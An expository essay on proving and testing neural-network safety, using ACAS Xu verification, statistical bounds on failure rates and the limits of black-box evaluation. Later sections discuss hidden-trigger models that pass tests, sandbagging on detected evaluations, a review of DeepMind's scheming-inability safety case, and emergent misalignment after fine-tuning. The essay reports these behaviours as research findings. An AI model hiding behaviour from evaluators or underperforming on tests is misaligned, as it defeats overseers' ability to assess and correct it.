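# Provable safety guarantees for trained neural networks through geometric control

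## What a safety guarantee for a trained network has to state

A provable safety guarantee for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network, as trained, has some stated property. The property might be that a drone's controller never issues a certain command, or that an image classifier keeps the same label when a few pixels change slightly. Several families of methods use geometry to seek such proofs. They treat a network's inputs, internal values or weights as points in a space, and reason about whole regions of that space at once. The motive for such guarantees comes from older engineering, where aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous certification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that equally safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict.

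A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. It takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a list of $m$ numbers, and its $k$ parameters, or weights, determine what it computes. We write the network as $f(\cdot\,;\theta):\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$, where $\theta\in\mathbb{R}^k$ is the list of parameters. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over a set of examples. Training searches for a good $\theta$ by changing it in small steps that tend to lower this loss. Training accounts for a safety rule only if someone writes it into the loss, and even then it only works to lower an average over examples.

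The standard test case in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which turned sensor readings into advice, with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One safety rule is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

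### Four parts

Turning that sentence into a guarantee takes a specification, a range, assumptions and a proof.

The **specification** is a precise statement of the property. In this example, the property is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten specifications for ACAS Xu, and one of them shows that a specification can be stricter than necessary. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks checked, 35 broke this rule, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, whatever it was.

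The **range** is the set of situations the specification covers. It is usually part of the specification, but it deserves separate attention because "straight ahead and closing" could mean many things. Katz and colleagues took it to mean a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, a heading almost exactly opposite, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They also left out three of the 45 networks, those for cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for another minute or more. A proof for this range does not show how the networks behave when the intruder is 1,900 feet away.

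**Assumptions** link the mathematics to the world. The rule above concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. The claim "The aircraft never collide" also depends on how the aircraft respond to an advisory and what the intruder does next. Dalrymple and colleagues call the mathematical description of all this a world model, and point out that without one, a developer can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. They also give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

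A less obvious assumption is that arithmetic is exact. Most proofs treat the weights and sums as real numbers, but computers round them. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. An attacker can also exploit them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave when operations run in a particular order or precision, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

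The last part is the **proof**, called a certificate, which someone else can check under the stated assumptions without trusting whoever produced it. Current practice falls somewhat short of this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of the field's annual competition. A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, which anyone can run through the network, but a tool that reports that the property holds doesn't have to supply anything further. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to back up a claimed violation, and the organisers list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

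### Soundness, completeness and access

A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies a network that violates the specification. Safety depends on soundness. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a violation. A sound but incomplete method may return "unknown" for a safe network, usually because it uses cautious bounds. For example, a method that bounds the two terms of $x-x$ separately, for $x$ between 0 and 1, gives a range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but too loose to show that the result is always 0. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network decisions, describes the same effect in methods that enclose a network's true values in wider bounds.

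A complete procedure can still fail to return an answer in the time available. The procedure of Katz and colleagues is sound and complete in theory, but it timed out on one of the ten properties, and on four of the 45 networks for another. Their program also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that this meant soundness was no longer guaranteed.

A guarantee of this kind requires access to the weights. *Black-box* evaluation judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, while *white-box* evaluation also uses its weights or internal activations. A black-box evaluator sees finitely many outputs, but a box of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. Without an assumption about how quickly the outputs can change between tested points, the network could give acceptable outputs at all of them and still give a forbidden one elsewhere in the box. White-box access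 removes that obstacle, but an evaluator who has it may still only test the network without proving anything about it.

### Three forms of guarantee

The first form covers every input in a set $D$:

$$\forall x\in D:\quad f(x;\theta)\in S.$$

The guarantee states that for every input in $D$, this network's output is in the acceptable set $S$. A verifier typically searches for a single input in $D$ with an unacceptable output. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. For the head-on rule, Katz and colleagues' program ruled out such an input in all 42 networks, in just under eight hours of computation. The search is NP-complete in general, so the running time of every known algorithm rises steeply in the worst case. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*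 (2026) reports that all existing verifiers are limited to networks far smaller than foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots.

The second form replaces "every" with an average. Let $\phi$ be a failure measure, equal to 1 when the network chooses the forbidden advisory and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be a probability distribution over situations $x$ and their correct answers $y$. Then

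$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta,x,y)\big]\le\delta.$$

This guarantee states that the failure measure is at most $\delta$ on average over situations drawn from $P$. It is much easier to establish for a large network, but much weaker. Suppose head-on encounters make up one in ten thousand of all encounters, and $\delta$ is one in a thousand. A network that gives the forbidden advisory in every head-on encounter still satisfies the guarantee by a wide margin.

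The average also depends on $P$. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs seen in training or testing and those met in use, and it can make the bound fail even if the network hasn't changed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make an earlier safety record unreliable. They advise developers to assume that shift will happen. A guarantee of the first form holds at every point of $D$, so it still holds when some inputs become more or less frequent, as long as they all stay inside $D$.

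Both forms concern one fixed $\theta$. Developers rarely leave $\theta$ alone: *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on new data, is routine, and it can erode safeguards even when nobody intends harm. The third form therefore covers every dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ on which someone might later train the model. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write it as

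$$\forall \mathcal{D}':\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta+\mathcal{M}(\theta,\mathcal{D}'),x,y)\big]\le\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the update mechanism, the procedure that takes the current weights and the new data and returns a change to the weights. Read aloud: "whatever dataset this procedure trains the model on, the resulting model's average failure is still at most $\delta$."

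The definition allows the new dataset to be chosen by an adversary. It also allows an empty dataset, so the original model must already meet the bound. It does not require the model to learn anything from the new data, so a mechanism that never changes the weights satisfies it trivially. The hard part is to leave room for learning, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to do by confining updates to a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region of weights in which every model is certified. The guarantee applies only to training with $\mathcal{M}$, so it does not hold if someone copies the ACAS Xu weights and retrains them with ordinary software.

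### How strong the word "guarantee" is

The head-on result for ACAS Xu is *deterministic*, meaning that it allows no exceptions within its range and assumptions. A *probabilistic* guarantee allows some chance of failure and is incomplete without the distribution over which that chance is calculated. This may be the distribution of situations met in use, as in the second form. Estimating the average from a finite sample adds the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cover with a statistical bound.

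The probability in a guarantee can also be taken over training runs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers a system trained only to estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no reward for the effects of its answers. The paper proves that training has a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still raise the risk of harm above a set threshold when deployed behind a safety filter. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones, and the paper gives arguments for this assumption. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. For collision avoidance, a bound of this kind would mean that few training runs yield a bad controller, but it would not certify the controller in a particular aircraft.

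*Asymptotic* guarantees hold in a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues mean estimates of the probability of harm that converge as computing resources grow. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the term a little differently, for an argument that high enough performance during training implies approximately the intended behaviour. In their sketch, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the claim is that near the game's best strategies a system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. They do not think the sketch yet supports a strong argument. They lack, for example, evidence that a model has actually tried its best strategies in training. Real training also stops at a finite point, so unless the theorem gives a rate of convergence, nobody can work out how much safety a given amount of training provides.

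Other predictions rest on experiment alone. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty behaviour. Such evidence can still support a *safety case*, which the UK AI Security Institute defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case can include a certificate, but it can also be persuasive without containing any proof.

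### Four spaces

"Geometric" methods differ mainly in the space where they draw their regions, and the choice of space largely settles which question they can answer.

The most familiar guarantees cover a region of *input space*. An ACAS Xu encounter is a point in five dimensions and the head-on rule covers a box of such points, so the guarantee must state that a network with fixed weights obeys the rule throughout the box. Sentences must first be converted to points. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe converts each sentence to a list of 30 numbers, draws the smallest box around a set of paraphrases of a sentence, and requires a proof that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class. Many of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and an unusual paraphrase may fall outside the box.

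Between input and output, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which is a point in *activation space*. A direction in this space may correspond to something meaningful, such as whether an intruder is ahead. Researchers use this space to study what information the network uses to reach its answer, and whether a developer can monitor or change that information.

In *parameter space* the whole network is one point, with about 13,000 coordinates for an ACAS Xu network. Fine-tuning moves the point. Guarantees of the third form belong in this space because they concern how far, and in which directions, the point can move before the network breaks its specification.

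The *loss landscape* is the surface formed by plotting the training loss $L(\theta)$ over parameter space. Its shape depends on the training data. Many low points may represent networks that fit the same examples but give different outputs for a head-on encounter missing from those examples, so it matters which point training reaches. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training data shape a network's internal structure, which in turn shapes its behaviour on new inputs, and that anyone who hopes to align a model through its data needs to understand both steps. Quantities such as the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks around a solution, describe the surface near a candidate and are relevant to which network training is likely to produce. To rule out "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, someone still has to check the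 finished weights over the box of inputs.

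## The case for testing, and what testing cannot show

Most of what developers know about a large network comes from running it and looking at the results, and this approach has a strong record. *You Are What You Eat* argues that alignment needs a theory of how a network's internal structure relates to its behaviour on new inputs, but acknowledges that deep learning reached its present capabilities with essentially no such theory. The paper also describes fine-tuning and training on human preferences as surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants.

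Tests also run the actual program on actual hardware, so they include the rounding errors that can invalidate a proof. Testers can add the tools, filters and instructions that surround the network when it is deployed. They don't need to write a formal specification first, as long as they can tell a bad answer from a good one.

If the trials are independent, a run of tests without failures gives a mathematical bound on a network's average failure rate. This bound applies to networks of any size, including those far too large for today's verifiers.

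### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws $n$ situations independently from a distribution $P$, and the network fails on each draw with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

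A network with a failure rate above $3/n$ has less than a one in twenty chance of getting through $n$ trials without failing. After $n$ trials without failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, a tester who follows the rule will announce a false bound at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of being safe. That probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

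The same calculation works for other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned controllers, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to language models to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are nearly worthless. The widely used AdvBench set contains 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its harm rate on similar prompts is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence. This result is useful evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. The table, based on Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a model with a given true harm rate passes with no harmful answers.

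| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts draws out a dangerous behaviour in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models, but in only 10% against acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, because that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. By Kaur's reckoning, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to supply as much evidence about a harm rate of one in a thousand. But this calculation depends on knowing both rates. To estimate the 90%, a laboratory has to run the same campaign on a model known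 to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

Tests can also help forecast failures too rare to have appeared yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which a tester can measure even when it is tiny. The method takes the ten riskiest queries in a test set, fits a line relating risk to rarity, and extends it to the riskiest query expected in a much larger set. Going from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts come with no confidence bound, and across the paper's tests of the riskiest query, the method gave an underestimate 34% of the time.

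### One in a billion

The rule of three requires about $3/p$ failure-free trials to bound a failure rate at $p$. A bound of one in a thousand takes about three thousand trials, and one in a billion takes about three billion. The earlier certification work on ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were independent and all free of failures, they would bound the failure rate at about two in a million.

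Aviation software often has to meet the stricter figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for it. A failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight means an average of ten billion hours between failures. One copy of the software would have to run for more than a million years before testers could expect to see a failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years. By their calculation, testing is practical only for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can run quickly in a test. For example, a program that receives one input a month, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing.

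Language models are closer to that exception than flight controllers are. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues, so three billion trials is on the order of a day's traffic. The main obstacle becomes judging the answers rather than running the model. An automatic judge that raised a false alarm on just one answer in ten thousand would still leave 300,000 answers for people to check. The developer also has to restart the count after each fine-tuning, unless there is a separate reason to think the failure rate hasn't risen. At billions of queries a day, even a failure rate of one in a billion means a few failures every day.

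### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often violate this assumption because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a model more likely to pass every prompt by chance.

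Repeated sampling also makes failure counts harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. Kaur points out that readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from these figures, even though users receive individual responses.

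When an AI agent carries out a dangerous task in several steps, how much safety a test record with no successes can show depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task of four steps. A tester starts the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. The record meets this goal for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures depend on an assumption the tests do not check, that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was from the tester's prepared starting points.

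### A trigger that tests rarely meet

Nearly everything above also assumes that test conditions resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This mismatch may be harmless, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with. But if a model fails only in a region of inputs that tests almost never reach and users reach all the time, a clean test record bounds the failure rate in testing but not in use.

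Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this into a theorem. The theorem concerns a model with a hidden internal state that certain inputs, called the *trigger*, switch on. On every other input, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The trigger appears with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. Losses run from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggered inputs and the average loss on the rest. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and used where it snows constantly, so $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\delta$ is close to 1.

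The proof compares two models, one safe and one with a trigger. A coin toss decides which one the evaluator gets, and the evaluator must estimate that model's risk in use from $m$ random test inputs.

1. Each input misses the trigger with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so all $m$ miss it with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
2. When they all miss, both models produce the same outputs, and the record gives no reason to prefer either. An evaluator in that position picks the wrong one half the time.
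3. The two models' true risks differ by at least $\delta L$. Any estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least $\delta L/2$.

Multiplying these together gives a floor under the expected error, for at least one of the two models, however the evaluator processes the results:

$$\text{expected error}\;\geq\;\frac{\delta L}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot(1-\varepsilon)^m=\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

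Suppose a trigger appears once in a million test inputs and once in ten real ones, so $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and $\delta=0.1$. If the model fails exactly when triggered, $L=1$. With $m=100{,}000$ tests, the expected error is at least about 0.023. The model would pass every test with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m\approx 0.905$, even though it fails in a tenth of its real uses.

To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the evaluator needs $\ln(20)/\varepsilon$ queries, or about three million. This is the rule of three again, applied to the trigger instead of the failure. A larger budget helps against a trigger this rare, but one ten times rarer would take thirty million queries. Three million clean tests would also give no information about $\delta$, because they would show only that the trigger is rare in testing, not how often users meet it.

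Real evaluators don't just draw inputs at random. They follow up on odd answers and choose the next question accordingly. Srivastava covers them by placing the trigger at random among the possible inputs, so that every query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting it, however cleverly the evaluator chooses. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

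This bound is weak because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the earlier one had $\delta$, since a randomly placed trigger is just as rare in use as in testing. With the numbers above, the bound is about 0.0000002, an error few people would worry about. The theorem therefore does not show that a model can pass clever questioning and then fail often in use. Cryptographic results show, under standard but unproven assumptions, that no efficient testing procedure can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour.

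### What access to the weights adds

An evaluator with white-box access can try to read the hidden state directly, using a *probe*, a classifier that takes the network's internal activations and guesses whether the state is on. Let $\alpha_0$ be the fraction of untriggered inputs that the probe labels correctly, and $\alpha_1$ the fraction of triggered ones. Srivastava defines its quality as $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 0 for a probe that guesses blindly and 1 for a perfect one. To estimate the risk in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with at most a probability $\eta$ of missing that target, the theorem states that

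$$m\;\geq\;\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from use are enough, along with the same number from testing. The trigger's rarity does not appear in the formula. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has $\gamma=0.8$. With a tolerance of 0.02 and $\eta=0.05$, it needs about 385,000 samples of each kind.

This result generously assumes that the hidden state has only two values, that the evaluator has samples from actual use, and that the probe's accuracy is known. Measuring $\alpha_1$ requires a supply of triggered inputs, which the evaluator lacked. The proof also has a gap, because it estimates the loss on triggered inputs from the test samples. If the trigger appears once in a million tests, 385,000 tests will more likely than not contain no triggered input. The formula can therefore be trusted only when both states appear often enough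 in testing to measure.

Much of the improvement also comes from the samples from actual use, which the black-box evaluator didn't have. An evaluator who could score the model's outputs on those samples wouldn't need a probe because, by a standard inequality, the plain average of about 4,600 scores would meet the same tolerance.

### Worst cases and ordinary failures

Srivastava states that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained networks contain such triggers. The floor of $\delta L/4$ depends on a model that is indistinguishable from a safe one everywhere outside the trigger. An ordinary car that handles snow badly would probably also handle sleet badly, which would give testers some warning. They could also think of snow and test the car in it. The bound for evaluators who choose their questions and the cryptographic limit also require a trigger placed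 where ingenuity does not help evaluators find it.

Testing can miss rare failures even when a model is not deceptive. A bug that appears once in a million independent trials takes about three million trials to find with 95% confidence. Related prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, for honest and deceptive models alike, and passing every test is evidence only about the distribution the prompts came from. A proof over a whole region of inputs does not rely on sampling, so it avoids the problem of running enough trials.

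The forecasts of Jones and colleagues work because ordinary failures show up occasionally in testing. A query that produces a harmful answer once in ten thousand samples is evidence of worse queries to come. The forecasts cannot detect a perfectly hidden trigger, because every query without the trigger has the same probabilities in the safe model and the unsafe one, which makes the forecast the same for both.

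Some models may fall between these cases without being designed to. Several networks can fit the same training data but behave differently on other inputs, and one of those differences may depend on whether the model is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model behaves badly only when it does not detect a test, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero however many prompts the tester writes, and $\delta$ could be large.

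### A safety case under outside review

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company reasoned that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model's test results suggested that it lacked these abilities. Reviewers raised doubts about the safety case, including the possibility of sandbagging.

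*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that took about four person-months. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the same insight, that the model could not finish its task without editing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted only about three distinct tests. Related prompts cause the same problem. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show these behaviours on these tests, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that it lacks the abilities it would need to do harm in actual use. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a limitation but offered no argument to rule it out.

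They also conclude, more generally, that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment decision requires. Developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can do this by black-box testing alone. They rely on work including Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), which argues that testing cannot establish such low probabilities without near-complete understanding of the system.

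This is a demanding standard, and Bloomfield co-wrote both works. For someone who accepted one failure in ten thousand, 30,000 failure-free, independent and representative trials would be enough. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether the safety case had informed a real decision or was a research exercise. But the overlapping tests and the weak link to actual use would be problems even under a much laxer standard. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind's case for being unusually explicit about its reasoning.

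### Is practice enough?

None of this refutes the view that developers can keep testing and fixing what breaks. *You Are What You Eat* uses history to argue against that view under the heading "Empiricism is Enough". The Industrial Revolution also began with tinkering. As engineers pushed steam engines to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and the British and French governments opened safety investigations. Making the engines safe then required a deeper theory of heat. The paper describes the same pattern in later machines, up to nuclear reactors, and predicts that advanced AI will similarly operate far outside the conditions of its training.

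The paper's own account weakens the comparison, because in it the engines came before the theory and accidents prompted the investigations. An empiricist could call the same history a success, since people built something useful, learned from its failures and developed the theory when they needed it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace early safety practice to this kind of experience, with engineers noting failures, passing on good practice and facing liability. They say this practice was refined in the age of high-pressure steam.

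Nuclear power is a better example of the need for theory. Nobody would want to discover a reactor's limits by trial and error, and the paper argues that modern plants could not run safely without a deep theoretical foundation. So the dispute depends largely on whether AI failures will be like early boiler explosions, which were terrible but local and instructive, or like reactor accidents, where even one is unacceptable. Testing is a reasonable way to manage the first kind. For the second, a developer would want to know in advance how the system behaves in untested conditions, and the paper admits that the understanding this requires may be intractable.

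## Why changing the training data does not settle behaviour

Developers who cannot test every situation in advance can try to control what the model learns. Most alignment methods already do this by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers, or on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *You Are What You Eat* argues that these techniques all work by changing the distribution of the training data. Like testing, they work on the largest models and need no formal specification.

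Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from removing data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. They tested the models on harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

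The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden topics, over 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering has worked less well on habits, such as toxicity, than on scientific facts. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or go along with a harmful request. Even for facts, the evidence consists of test scores and so has the limits of any testing.

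### Data that fit more than one rule

*Underspecification* is the situation in which training data fit several solutions that behave differently on other inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a case small enough to work through by hand. A network reads a sequence of parentheses and answers "true" or "false". Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a sequence of length $n$. Two rules are of interest:

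- **Equal-Count** answers "true" when $o(n)=c(n)$.
- **Nested** answers "true" when $o(n)=c(n)$ and also $o(j)\ge c(j)$ for every $j$, so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

The easiest way to apply both rules is to keep a running balance, adding one for each opening parenthesis and subtracting one for each closing parenthesis. Equal-Count requires only that the balance end at zero, while Nested also requires that it never drop below zero.

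| Sequence | Running balance | Equal-Count | Nested | Eligible for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | no |

In the last row, the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened, and the fourth makes the counts equal again. Li and colleagues left every sequence with equal counts but improper nesting out of the training data, so both rules fit the data perfectly. Of the 184,756 sequences of length 20 with equal counts, only 16,796 nest properly.

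They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 200,000 distinct sequences. Every one reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the kinds it had trained on. The researchers then tried 1,000 of the excluded sequences:

| Answers on the excluded sequences | Models |
|---|---|
| "True" every time, exactly as Equal-Count requires | 66 |
| "False" at least 90% of the time, close to Nested | 28 |
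| Decided by the first symbol alone | 18 |
| Other mixtures | 158 |

Only three of the 28 followed Nested without exception. The 18 models in the third row make it hardest to list the possible solutions in advance. On the excluded sequences, they answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They did not use this rule on the training data, where it gives wrong answers. The training data permit any pattern of answers on the excluded sequences, so 1,000 such sequences allow $2^{1000}$ patterns.

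The differences between the models came from factors other than the content of the data. No single-layer network learned the Nested rule. Weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero, favoured Equal-Count in networks of one or three layers and Nested in networks of two. In the most extreme cases, changing the random starting point or the order of the examples changed a model's score on the excluded sequences by more than 90 percentage points. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 new models of one design and again found that most learned Equal-Count, though adding sequences on which both rules agree could shift the split.

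Li and colleagues saw a similar division outside the toy problem of parentheses, in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. Some networks learned to move the first auxiliary verb to the front and others learned to move the main clause's auxiliary, because both rules fitted the training sentences.

### Effects beyond the topic of the data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code containing security vulnerabilities, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity. A developer who checked only the model's code would have missed this effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as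 educational, so vulnerable code alone did not cause it.

How often training on insecure code leads to misaligned answers depends heavily on the measurement. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed beforehand. They ran a larger test with 240 neutral sentence openings and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in only one of the two runs.

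Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven affected runs, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, still showed none at step 8 of 40. The dataset alone did not determine behaviour, because the same examples led to different behaviour depending on when training stopped. They found the safe checkpoints by testing for misalignment, so a developer using this method has to know what to test for.

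*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which models became misaligned after training on individually harmless examples, such as aesthetic preferences or facts that together suggest a certain persona. The paper's benchmark covers eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, and scores eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the topic of the training data. For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no effect, which suggests that the misbehaviour came from the answers in the data rather than from the topic or from fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The paper also warns that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes the standard evaluation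 but misbehaves when a particular context appears.

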